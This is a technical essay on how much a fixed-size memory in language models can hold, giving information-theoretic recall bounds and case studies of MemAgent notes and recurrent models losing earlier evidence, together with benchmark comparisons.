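The image also saves less computation than you might expect from these numbers, because MemOCR uses it only for the final answer. While reading, the model still keeps its note as text of up to 2,048 tokens and rewrites it after every chunk. On a text with 700 chunks, the image would reduce the computation in only one of 701 steps.

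## How much a fixed memory can hold

A fixed-size memory can hold only a finite number of different contents, which limits what any model can recall from it, however well trained. The limit is severe when the text is unpredictable and the model gets the question only after reading. It is much less severe when the text is ordinary prose or the model knows the question from the start. Current models tend to fail well before they reach this limit, so it explains only some of their errors.

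### Counting the states

A memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ states. A list of 20 coin flips has $2^{20}$ possible versions, about a million, so a memory of 19 bits must end up in the same state for at least two of them. Those two lists differ in at least one flip, and the model can't be reliably right about that flip in both cases. More computation after reading doesn't help, because it starts from the same state in both cases.

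The number of bits a memory needs depends on what people may ask. A memory is *sufficient* for a set of questions if it preserves everything the answers depend on: whenever two texts lead to the same memory, every question in the set must have the same answer for both, even after the same further text is added to each. If we group together texts that give the same answers to every question after every continuation, a sufficient memory needs a separate state for each group. Its minimum size in bits is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. For a list of 20 coin flips, the memory needs 20 bits if people may ask about any flip, because every list is its own group. If they only ask whether the number of heads is even, it needs one bit, because there are two groups.

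The goal of Zhang and colleagues' Absorber method is close to this definition, but its standard is the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### A bound for questions that come after reading

Suppose a text consists of $d$ independent fair coin flips $X_1, \dots, X_d$. A model reads them, keeps a memory $W$ of $b$ bits, and only then receives a random position $Z$ and has to report $X_Z$. A classical argument, which *Preview-Guided Memory* applies to models that read in chunks, shows that

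$$b \ge d\,[1 - h_2(e)], \qquad h_2(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

Here $e$ is the error rate. The *binary entropy* $h_2(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability $e$ happens. It is 0 when $e = 0$ and 1 when $e = 1/2$. The proof takes four steps, in which $H(X \mid W)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $W$ is known.

1. The flips contain $d$ bits of uncertainty. A memory with $2^b$ states can remove at most $b$ of them, so $H(X \mid W) \ge d - b$.
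2. The uncertainty about all the flips together is at most the sum of the uncertainties about each one: $H(X \mid W) \le \sum_j H(X_j \mid W)$.
3. Let $e_j$ be the error rate of the best guess at flip $j$. Anyone who has the memory can work out this guess, and then only needs to learn whether it is wrong to recover the flip. So $H(X_j \mid W) \le h_2(e_j)$.
4. The graph of $h_2$ bends downwards, so the average of the $h_2(e_j)$ is at most $h_2$ of the average error: $\sum_j h_2(e_j) \le d\,h_2(e)$.

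Together these give $d - b \le d\,h_2(e)$, which is the bound.

For 1,000 flips and an error rate of 10%, $h_2(0.1)$ is 0.469, so the memory needs at least 531 bits. An error rate of 1% requires 919 bits, and 25% requires 189. Storing 800 flips and guessing the other 200 gives 10% errors on average but takes 800 bits. Better codes have a small chance of error on every flip, and for long lists they can come close to 531 bits per 1,000 flips.

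The proof does not depend on how the memory changes from token to token. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) notes the same about its own version of the limit, which depends only on the number of entries in the state and the precision of each. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a similar limit for recalling whole tokens. A delta rule or a decay gate can therefore bring a model closer to the limit but not past it. Interference between stored items causes additional loss.

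### When the position comes first

If the model is given the position $Z$ before it starts reading, it can store that flip and ignore the rest. One bit is then enough to answer without errors for a list of any length.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained small models to find a short sequence in a string of at most 30 tokens and output what followed it. When the sequence came after the string, models with a fixed-size state did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, the same kinds of model kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and did better than some of the transformers.

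Order also matters when both parts of the input are data. Suppose a model reads 1,000 names and then a list of four, and has to say which names appear in both. It has to remember all 1,000, but if the short list came first, it would only have to remember four. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) shows that the memory needed for a single reading depends on the size of the first set. If the model reads everything twice, a memory proportional to the smaller set can be enough, whichever comes first. Repeating the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks.

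Multi-hop questions fall between these cases, because the model has the question but the question doesn't identify the fact to keep. In the formal example in *Preview-Guided Memory*, the first chunk contains the flips and the second gives a position. The question is always what the flip at that position was, so having the question in advance doesn't help, and the full bound applies.

Real questions usually tell the reader more about what to keep. One of the paper's test questions asks for the birth date of the author whose novel became the film *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush*. MemAgent recorded Hunter Davies's birth date at chunk 11, dropped it at chunk 16, and reached the entry naming him as the author at chunk 22. Until then, a cautious reader would have had to keep the birth date of every writer it came across but could have ignored nearly everything else. For 100 writers, at about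 15 bits per date within one century, the dates need around 1,500 bits, plus space for the names. In ordinary writing, at perhaps 15 tokens per writer, the same list needs about 1,500 tokens, which is more than MemAgent's note can hold.

### The ceiling for a written note

With Qwen2.5's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token in a note can carry at most $\log_2 152{,}000$, or 17.2 bits. A note of 1,024 tokens therefore has a ceiling of about 17,600 bits. (Allowing shorter notes as well adds at most another 17 bits.)

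A random ten-digit phone number contains 33 bits, so such a note could hold about 530 of them, with no room for the names. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a memory of $B$ bits that stores $N$ independent items holds on average at most $B/N$ bits about whichever item is later requested. With 5,300 phone numbers, that limit is 3.3 bits, or one digit. By the same paper's error bound, at least 87% of the answers would be wrong.

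A readable note holds far less than the ceiling. Tokens carry the full 17.2 bits each only if every sequence of tokens is equally likely, and almost all such sequences are gibberish. Readable text is much more predictable, so each token carries less information. In *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), a 360-million-parameter transformer had an average loss on mixed text equivalent to 3.2 bits per token. At that rate, 1,024 tokens of prose carry about 3,300 bits, less than a fifth of the ceiling. A stronger model would predict the text better, which would lower the estimate.

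*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats the memory as a single message from someone who has read the text to someone who has only the question. The smallest adequate memory is then the shortest message that lets the second person answer the question. Computer scientists have already worked out its length for many kinds of question, including membership, which asks whether a given item was on a list.

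In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 received a list of 15,000 web addresses, which Anthropic's compaction service then shortened. This service replaces a long conversation with a summary. The instructions stated that the only questions to follow would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters, and described the list in general terms, with mentions of topics such as fake PayPal pages and Canadian hockey. With these summaries, the model got between 50.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in view, it got 2% wrong.

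A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that marks each item at a few positions in a row of bits, would get about 32% of the questions wrong at the same size. The theoretical minimum for filters of this type is about 26%. So no summary this short could have allowed accurate answers, but a better use of the same bits would have preserved some of the information. The test covers only one service and one unusual task, checking whether an item is in a long list, which is about the worst case for a prose summary.

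### Copying

Copying a random text makes the counting argument especially strict. Let the text have $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, all equally likely. Once the model has read it, the copy depends only on the state, so a memory of $b$ bits can lead to at most $2^b$ different copies. There are $D^L$ possible texts, so

$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

Jelassi and colleagues prove this for every model with a fixed-size state. Each missing bit halves the maximum chance of success, so a memory ten bits too small has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance. Answering a question about one randomly chosen flip takes less memory, since 531 bits per thousand flips can give 90% accuracy.

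They also construct a two-layer transformer that copies very long random strings almost without error. To choose the next token, it finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs the token that followed them. This is consistent with the counting argument, because the transformer's key-value cache grows with the string.

In the experiments, fixed-state models fell behind transformers on strings much shorter than those for which the theorem guarantees a gap. The best fixed-state model needed about 100 times as many examples as a transformer to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the researchers trained models on strings of at most 50 letters, the fixed-state models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. The fixed-state models still had room in memory, since a string of 1,000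 random letters contains only about 4,700 bits and a state of just 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold 32,000. They failed because they had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths they were trained on.

The same happened with models trained on ordinary text. In one test, models were given a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for one of the numbers. Once the list had 70 entries or more, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy phone numbers contain about 2,300 bits. That Mamba model's state has about 5.2 million numbers across its 64 layers, according to the formula in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. Even at 8 bits per number, this is about 42 million bits, more than 2,000 times the upper limit for MemAgent's note.

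### Recall and the size of the state

State size still matters, even though these models use their states poorly. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, trained several architectures on *associative recall*, in which the model reads key-value pairs and then has to give the values for several keys. They varied the state size within each architecture. A larger state almost always improved recall, but recall differed considerably between architectures with states of the same size. Mamba used its space best among the earlier designs, and Based, their own design combining linear attention with attention over a short window, used it better still. They also proved that exact recall requires a state that grows in proportion to the number of pairs. A fixed-size state therefore can't recall an unlimited number of pairs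 exactly, but a better design could still recall more with the same space.

Their language models show why perplexity, the usual score, can hide this. The three models in the table each have about 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better in the other rows. SWDE and FDA test how well a model extracts facts from documents.

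| Test | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| SWDE | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| FDA | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The transformer and Mamba differ by 3% in perplexity and score nearly the same on short common-sense questions, but the transformer gets nearly six times as many answers right on FDA.

One reason for the waste of space may be that predicting the next token rarely requires a model to store its whole input. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, took the final vector that a language model computes for a passage and trained a second network to reconstruct the passage from it. With models trained to predict the next token, the second network recovered about 5% of 512 tokens, hardly more than with an untrained model. When Badger trained the first network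 to make reconstruction possible, up to 99.6% of the tokens in 256-token passages came back. So a single vector has room for a page of text, but ordinary training doesn't put one there. (Next-token models can look back at the other tokens' vectors, so they have little reason to pack everything into the last one.)

Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't remove the limit either. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text cannot solve associative recall on long enough inputs, whatever intermediate reasoning it writes first. The proof again treats the state as a message to someone who has the question, and later reasoning cannot recover information the message left out. The length of text a model can recall from is therefore at most proportional to the size of its state.

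A task can require recall even when it involves no explicit lookup. One example, from Wen and colleagues, is deciding whether a network of points and lines is a tree, which means that exactly one path connects any two points. Suppose many points are each connected to one of two hubs, and the last line in the description joins two consecutive points, $k$ and $k+1$. This line joins the two halves into a tree if the points have different hubs, but closes a loop if they share one. Since $k$ comes last, the model has to remember for every consecutive pair whether the two points share a hub.

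### Tasks that need little memory

The length of the text doesn't matter when a small summary is sufficient. To find the largest of a million numbers between 0 and 1,000, a model only has to keep the largest so far, which takes 10 bits. The total of those numbers is at most a billion and fits in 30 bits. But a small change to a task can greatly increase the memory it needs. Counting the words in a novel takes a single number, while counting the *different* words requires a record of which ones have already appeared, so that the model can tell whether the next word is new.

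Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, built a more realistic example from access logs. Events grant, withdraw or restore a service's permission to write to a database, and the model has to determine whether the service may write now. Each of the 24 pairs of service and database has seven possible states, because it is either blank or has a grant or a withdrawal at one of three levels of authority. Another 48 yes-or-no entries record groups and time windows. If no permission has an expiry date, the whole table needs at most $24\log_2 7 + 48$ bits, or about 115, regardless of the number of events.

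In this task, a small memory can work better than the full text. Qwen2.5-14B answered 83% of questions correctly from a log of 8 events but only 48% from a log of 256, where guessing would give 50%. The much stronger gpt-oss-120b got 87% right from a log of 1,024 events, and 99% when it instead read the current table, which took about a twentieth of the tokens. Ordinary code updated that table after a model parsed each event. When Qwen2.5-14B had to keep the table itself as a written note, its answers after 256 events were no better than chance, although it used on average only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. Writing out all 72 entries in readable form would take about 1,440 tokens, at about 20 tokens per entry, while seven tokens could in theory hold 115 bits.

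Which information a memory keeps can matter more than how much it holds. Suppose a system keeps 10 lines from a log of 101 events about one service, choosing them by relevance to the question and not by their order. Guo and Guo construct logs in which swapping the last two events reverses the answer, and show that on these logs any such system is wrong at least 40% of the time. Keeping only the most recent valid event would be enough to answer correctly.

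Prediction can also require little memory. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study sequences from a known random process that moves among a few hidden conditions. To predict any part of the future to within an error $\varepsilon$, a memory needs a number of bits proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, however long the past is, because the effects of old evidence and old rounding errors fade. If the model continues the sequence from its own output, its errors add up, and generating $T$ tokens can require memory of order $\log(T/\varepsilon)$, which still grows very slowly with $T$. These results apply only to predicting what comes next, and a memory sufficient for that may be useless for answering a question about what the text said.

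### Does redundancy rescue the fixed memory?

The bounds above prove that no architecture or training can let a fixed-size memory answer arbitrary later questions about an unlimited amount of independent information. They use coin flips, random strings and unrelated phone numbers. Natural text is much more repetitive, and people ask about only a small part of it. Only measurement can show how much independent information a real text contains and how much of it is needed to answer real questions.

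A long text doesn't fit in a written note even after its redundancy is removed. At 3.2 bits per token, the 3.5 million tokens of MemAgent's longest test contain about 11 million bits, over 600 times the most the note can hold. MemAgent can do well on that test only because it has the question and needs just a few sentences of the text. The Mamba state, a large vector memory, has 42 million bits, which would in principle be enough for the whole compressed text.

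Jelassi and colleagues found direct evidence that redundancy helps. They had models copy passages from web pages, then copy the passages again with the words shuffled. Both architectures did worse on the shuffled passages, but Mamba's performance fell more, and even the largest Mamba model made no perfect copies of shuffled passages 300 tokens long.

*L²M* (2025) finds that the information shared between the first and second parts of a text grows as a power of the text's length. A fixed state must therefore eventually become too small to hold all of it, even though text is compressible. The growth can be slow; if the exponent were one half, a text 100 times as long would need only 10 times the memory. The result doesn't show how much worse a model gets when its state is somewhat too small, or whether the missing information is needed to answer a user's question.

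In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues traced much of the practical loss to tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as a surname after an unusual first name. These were 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction between transformers and a group of more efficient models. At about 360 million parameters, RWKV had a perplexity of 3.8 on these tokens, compared with 2.0 for the transformer. On all other tokens RWKV was slightly ahead, at 10.5 against 10.6. So most text is redundant enough for the more efficient models to predict about as well as transformers do, and their losses are concentrated in names and other details specific to the text. These models were 2023 designs that mostly mixed tokens in fixed patterns, so limited memory isn't the only cause of their losses.

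The other half of the argument, that questions need only a little of the text, is weaker when there are several questions. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced short passages to a quarter of their tokens by keeping the sentences that a model judged necessary for one question. Compared with deleting sentences at random, this raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points but made no detectable difference on later questions about the same passages (−0.4 points). Accuracy was higher than with random deletion on later questions that relied on some of the same sentences, and lower on those that didn't. On two other datasets, where each question was whether a claim was true, selecting sentences for the first claim also improved accuracy on later claims, though on one dataset the gain disappeared when answers had to be based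 on the remaining text.

Deleting individual words worked much better on the passages. LLMLingua-2 drops words that are easy to do without, and chooses them without using the question. With a quarter of the tokens, accuracy on later questions was 80.8%, compared with 68.3% after random deletion of sentences and about 88% with the full text. Word deletion works here because the text is redundant, and a reader can usually guess a missing "the" or "was". The advantage was no longer detectable on records of software agents at work, where later steps needed exact identifiers, which, like the digits of an order number, can't be guessed from the surrounding words.

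## How earlier evidence gets lost in practice

Models with a fixed-size memory usually lose evidence long before they run out of space. A model that keeps written notes may fill them with irrelevant entries, skip a fact whose importance isn't clear yet, or record a fact and later remove it. Models with vector memories often fail because they were never trained to use or clear their state. Better training and update rules might prevent most of these losses, but a larger memory would not.

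### Three facts that MemAgent lost

Yu and colleagues published the notes that MemAgent wrote during several failed runs. In one, it had to name the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. Warrier is a singer who used to work for Tata Consultancy Services, which has its headquarters in Mumbai. The article on Tata came at chunk 289 and the one on Warrier at chunk 433, about 2.2 million tokens into the text.

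Because the question mentioned a headquarters, the model recorded company headquarters as it read. By chunk 60 its note listed a Canadian pizza chain and a car parts manufacturer, and by chunk 289 the note was full. When the model read the article on Tata, it mentioned Mumbai in the remarks that open each note. In the next note it replaced those remarks and put Tata at the end of the list, where the length limit cut the entry off after "an Indian multinational information technology (". The model shortened the list at chunk 317, but Mumbai was already gone. When it reached Warrier's article, it correctly connected him to Tata but placed the company in Faridabad, a city apparently left over from another entry.

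The note was full, but most of it was unnecessary. It described companies in whole sentences and listed one pizza chain twice. At around ten tokens for each name and city, its 1,024 tokens could have held about 100 companies.

In another run, the model had to name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. Chunk 143 contained an article on the actor Brian Doyle-Murray, the older brother of Bill Murray. The model mentioned the brothers in its remarks as not directly relevant and left them off its list. By chunk 185, the remarks had disappeared from the note. Chunk 215 named Doyle-Murray as a guest star, but by then the note contained nothing about his family.

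A larger note would not have helped, because the model never selected this fact to keep. It did list the racing driver Martin Truex Jr. and his younger brother Ryan, who were no more relevant at that point. The Truex entry and the question both contain the words "younger brother", while the other article calls Doyle-Murray an "older brother". The model may just have been matching words, but one case can't establish that.

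Agents that take notes before they receive an instruction have even less information about which details to keep. *MemU-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate apps on a user's behalf, describes an agent that summarised the user's earlier actions and left out the detail that a later instruction depended on. The agent then searched several apps without finding it.

In the third case, described earlier, MemAgent stored Hunter Davies's birth date at chunk 11 and dropped it at chunk 16, six chunks before reaching the text that showed why the date mattered. Chunk 16 contained an entry on a nursery rhyme with the same title as the film in the question. Perhaps that entry seemed more relevant. The model answered 24 February 1936 instead of 7 January 1936. *Preview-Guided Memory* also reports a geographical case at the same text length. The model dropped Newport, the seat of Sullivan County,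 after chunk 17, but did not reach the text placing the location in the question in that county until chunk 22.

These losses happened within a few rewrites rather than gradually over hundreds of steps. A fact can also survive a rewrite at a distracting passage. *Preview-Guided Memory* proposes a reader that skims the text before taking notes, and this reader kept Davies's birth date. Because it can leave its note unchanged, the researchers forced it to write a new one at chunk 16, and the date still survived. This reader was trained differently and also had an outline of nearby passages, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two explains the result.

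### How many facts survive

Suppose a fact survives each rewrite with probability $s$, whatever happened before. After $n$ rewrites it is still in the note with probability $s^n$. For the 700 rewrites in MemAgent's longest test,

$$0.999^{700} \approx 0.50, \qquad 0.9999^{700} \approx 0.93.$$

A model that loses a fact once in a thousand rewrites therefore keeps a fact from the first chunk only about half the time. To keep it 93% of the time, the model would have to lose a fact only once in ten thousand rewrites.

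Most facts come later and go through fewer rewrites. For a fact at a random position, the average chance of survival is

$$\frac{1 - s^n}{n(1-s)},$$

which gives 72% for $s = 0.999$ and 97% for $s = 0.9999$. If a question needs two facts from independent random positions, both survive 52% or 93% of the time.

This calculation assumes a constant loss rate and independent losses, but the three traces give reasons to doubt both. When the note is full, several entries are at risk at once, and a passage with a misleading title is more likely to cause a loss than an ordinary one. A fact that obviously answers the question is also less likely to be lost than one whose use isn't clear yet.

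An audit in *Preview-Guided Memory* provides data to test the assumption. It covers MemAgent-7B's final notes for 128 HotpotQA questions at each of five text lengths. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, and these questions have 323 such supporting facts in total. On average, the notes fully preserved 65.5% of them.

| Length of text | Updates (approximate) | Facts kept | Correct answers |
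|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 6 | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| 112,000 | 23 | 70.6% | 75.8% |
| 224,000 | 46 | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| 448,000 | 91 | 62.5% | 72.7% |
| 896,000 | 181 | 60.1% | 75.0% |

A third of the facts were missing after six updates, but the next 175 updates removed only about seven percentage points more. A constant loss rate doesn't fit this pattern, because a rate high enough to remove a third of the facts in six updates would leave almost none after 181.

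The numbers fit better if the model either records a fact properly when it first sees it or loses it almost immediately. Facts that get past this stage then disappear slowly, with roughly 1 in 700 lost per rewrite. That rate is very uncertain because the decline from 67.5% to 60.1% is only about twice its standard error. But the pattern agrees with the earlier test in which MemAgent did no worse when evidence came at the very start of the text.

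MemAgent answered 75.8% of the questions correctly despite losing a third of the facts. Each question has about 2.5 supporting sentences. If the model needed all of them and lost them independently, only about 34% of its notes would contain enough to answer. Accuracy can be higher because the model can safely drop a sentence that links two people once it has followed the link, and a note can contain the answer without preserving the whole supporting sentence.

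When the paper's own reader went through every chunk, it kept 86.3% of the facts but answered only 75.0% of the questions correctly. It kept 21 percentage points more of the facts than MemAgent did but answered no more questions correctly. This is further evidence that the retention figure, which describes what is in the notes, is a poor guide to how many wrong answers the lost facts cause.

### Recurrent models that do better with less text

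Researchers can't read vector memories like notes, so they have to infer what the memories lost from the model's answers. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B between 15 and 160 key-value pairs and asked for one of the values. They padded every input to 1,200 tokens so that only the number of pairs changed. The model got slightly over 80% right with few pairs, but with many it could recall only a handful.

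Their remedy is to split the text into chunks and have the model read each one separately, together with the question, so that no single state has to hold the whole text. The system discards chunks for which the model outputs that the answer isn't there. From the rest, it picks the chunk that gives the most certain prediction of the answer's first token, and the model generates its answer from that chunk alone.

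This raised average LongBench scores, in relative terms, by 14% for Falcon3-Mamba-7B, 28% for Falcon-Mamba-7B, 50% for RecurrentGemma-9B and 51% for RWKV6-Finch-7B. Most of the models had trained on texts at least as long as the test texts, so unfamiliar length doesn't explain the improvement.

On HotpotQA questions, Falcon-Mamba sometimes did better when given an arbitrary 3,000-token chunk of the text than when given all of it.

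| What the model answers from | Up to 4,000 tokens | 4,000 to 8,000 | Over 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 36.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Random chunk | 35.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| Chunk with the most certain answer | 39.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

For texts over 8,000 tokens, the models scored nine points higher when given a random chunk than when given the whole text, even though the chunk often can't have contained the answer. One chunk also worked surprisingly well for questions that are supposed to need facts from two places. Either many of these questions don't need both facts, or the models couldn't combine distant facts in the first place, a possibility that Ben-Kish and colleagues raise.

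The state has plenty of bits to store the text, although they call the problem an overflow of limited memory capacity. Each layer of Falcon-Mamba holds $4{,}096 \times 16$, or 65,536, numbers. Even at 8 bits per number, a single layer could store about 524,000 bits, while 1,200 tokens contain at most about 20,000.

Interference is a more plausible explanation. The keys in this model have only 16 entries, so no more than 16 of them can be at right angles to one another, and two random keys typically overlap by about 0.25. That limits how many pairs the model can store without interference, however many bits the state could hold. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two-layer Mamba models to recall up to 128 pairs. Models with larger states recalled more, but most still fell short of 128, so training on the task was not enough to remove the limit.

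### A 600-token horizon

In *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (August 2026), Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues tried to measure how far back a small recurrent model can recall information. The model has 1.2 billion parameters and a 192-kilobyte state. It reads each passage in advance, and the system saves the resulting state. When a question arrives, the system loads this state and the model answers without rereading the passage.

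They compared this with giving the same model the passage and question together, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The score is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. For passages under 600 tokens, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. From 600 to 1,200 tokens, the saved state was 3.5 points behind, and for passages of 2,400 tokens or more it scored 45.0, against 60.0 when the model read the passage and question together. Gopal and colleagues conclude that the model's memory reaches back about 600 tokens.

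This conclusion conflicts with a theorem in the same paper. A recurrent model that reads a passage and then a question goes through the same states whether or not the system saves and reloads the state in between, so the two methods should score the same at every length, apart from rounding. The paper attributes the gap to ordinary reading's access to every token by its position. A recurrent model without attention has no such access, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

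The score with a saved state fell from 65.0 on the shortest passages to 45.0 on the longest, though long passages may also be harder. Elsewhere, the paper estimates the effective memory at about 256 tokens, so 600 tokens is at best a rough estimate for one small model. Capacity can't explain such a short memory, because 600 tokens from this model's vocabulary contain at most 9,000 bits and its state can hold about 1.6 million.

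### Models that never learned to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that Mamba-2 lost recent information because it retained old information. They hid a five-digit passkey in a long text and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model retrieved it almost perfectly up to 8,000 tokens, the length of their training texts. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, including for passkeys the model had just read.

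Mamba-2 has decay gates that should let old tokens fade while the state keeps the latest ones, but in the layer that Chen and colleagues examined, some heads still held the first token at over 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. The state was large enough for texts of that length, so the model could predict well in training without clearing anything. On longer texts, old information built up and interfered with everything else. With further training, a model trained on 512-token texts got better at finding passkeys within that length but worse at finding them in longer texts.

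If this explanation is right, forcing the model to forget should help. One method did this by multiplying every decay gate by 0.9999 and reducing the strength of new writes by a quarter. That factor shrinks an item to 44% of its former strength over 8,192 tokens, and to 4% over 32,768. Without any retraining, predictions improved on long texts but got slightly worse on short ones.

Another method removed everything before the last $r$ tokens. The state is a weighted sum of everything written to it, so the system can subtract an older copy:

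$$S_t^{(r)} = S_t - \gamma_{t-r+1:t}\, S_{t-r},$$

where $\gamma_{t-r+1:t}$ is again the product of the decay factors over those tokens.

Training on longer texts is a more lasting solution. Models with larger states needed proportionally longer training texts before they learned to forget. With continued training, a model with 370 million parameters found the passkey almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. The failures at 16,000 tokens were therefore due to how the models were trained, at least for this task. But a five-digit number contains only 17 bits, so the result doesn't show that a trained model could remember much more than that from such a long text.

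*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later traced a related problem to the fixed numbers that determine how fast Mamba's state shrinks. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters reading mathematical texts, the largest state norm (a measure of the size of the state's entries) rose from 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000 and then levelled off. Layers that receive such unusually large values may no longer work as they did in training. Rescaling the shrinkage rates after training improved the model's predictions and passkey retrieval on long texts, again without making the state larger.

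With written notes, too, the model's skill at using the space matters as well as the amount of space. Reinforcement learning helped MemAgent much more than longer notes did. Even a note that fits everything can be hard for the model to use. In the access-log task described earlier, Guo and Guo tried a compact code that took about 10.5 tokens per entry, roughly half as many as plain language, but the models decoded it less reliably.

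### Sliding windows against converted models

Training a large model with linear attention from scratch is expensive, so many researchers *retrofit* a finished transformer by replacing its full attention with linear attention and training it briefly to recover its abilities. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with a much simpler alternative that needs no training, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens and the first four tokens of the text. The first four matter because transformers direct a lot of attention there regardless of content, and their output breaks down without those tokens.

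The simple method, a 512-token attention window, usually did better than the retrofitted models. In the hardest of three needle tests, with 4,000 tokens of text, it found 23.0% of the needles. LoLCATs, a retrofitted model that combines linear attention with a window of the same size, found 5.8%, and full attention found 99.8%. Averaged over several tests with texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the simple method scored higher than the retrofitted models for all five transformers tested.

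This doesn't mean a sliding window has a good memory. A 512-token window covers about an eighth of the text in the needle test, so it should find about an eighth of the needles without remembering anything earlier. It found somewhat more, perhaps because information from further back can reach it through several layers. Surprisingly, adding a linear memory to the window made the results worse.

The comparison also gives the window an advantage in storage, since the researchers measured that a 512-token window took up more memory than a linear-attention state, while a 64-token window took up less. With the 64-token window, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 17.7% on the longer tests, compared with 23.1% for QRWKV7, a retrofitted version of the same model. QRWKV6, a retrofitted 32-billion-parameter model, scored 27.3% on LongBench, well above the 17.4% for the 512-token window.

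Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did not test hybrid models with full-attention layers or models trained with linear attention from the start, so their result counts more against converting existing models with little compute than against linear attention in general. None of the fixed-memory methods came close to full attention. On RULER tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.6% with full attention and 22.7% with the 512-token window, and its retrofitted versions scored 5.0% and 10.9%.

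*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why conversion works so badly. The study tested LoLCATs models with parts switched off. On six short question sets, the converted Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.1% with both the window and the linear part running, and 71.5% with the window alone. With the linear part alone, it scored 34.0%, practically the same as with no attention at all (33.9%). After training, the model made practically no use of its long-term memory, much like Gated DeltaNet when combined with a window. This didn't show in the overall scores because the test questions were short.

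The cause seems to be the training objective. LoLCATs trains the two parts together to reproduce the output of full attention. The window can do most of this by itself, so the training does little to improve the linear part. With Mistral-7B, the linear part scored 35.4% on its own after joint training. When the researchers trained it to reproduce full attention without the window, it scored 47.2%, still far below the original model's 68.3%. They also propose randomly switching off the window during training so that the model has to use both parts.

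### What the benchmarks show

Written memories lose very little on the simplest tests. On the needle tests described earlier, even the 7B version of MemAgent averaged 96.6% at 512,000 tokens. These tests show that once MemAgent has recognised a relevant fact, it can copy it through about 100 rewrites, but they don't test whether it would recognise a less obvious clue, such as the one about Bill Murray's brother.

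Good next-token prediction on very long texts is even weaker evidence that a model remembers earlier text. *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) proves that a model can predict an endless text as well as possible while remembering only its last $W$ tokens. In the proof, each token depends only on the $W$ tokens before it, so a model that keeps just those tokens makes the best possible predictions. If the model is then asked for a random symbol that appeared $W + 1$ tokens ago, it can only guess.

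LongBench v2 is much harder than a needle test. It has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on texts of 8,000 to two million words, including documents, long conversations and code. In *Preview-Guided Memory*'s evaluation, MemAgent-7B answered 29.0% correctly. Guessing gives 25%, and people scored 53.7%. The standard error is about two points, so MemAgent is probably slightly better than chance.

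The memory does not explain all of this. Qwen2.5-7B, the model MemAgent started from, scored 28.8% without a written memory, a difference of one question. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, reached 42.1% when Ben-Kish and colleagues tested it with an extended context window. So the questions are answerable, but a 7B model may be too weak to answer most of them even when given the evidence.

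The scores by length are more informative.

| Length of text | MemAgent-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 words | 29.4% | 36.7% |
| 32,000 to 128,000 words | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Over 128,000 words | 29.6% | 23.1% |

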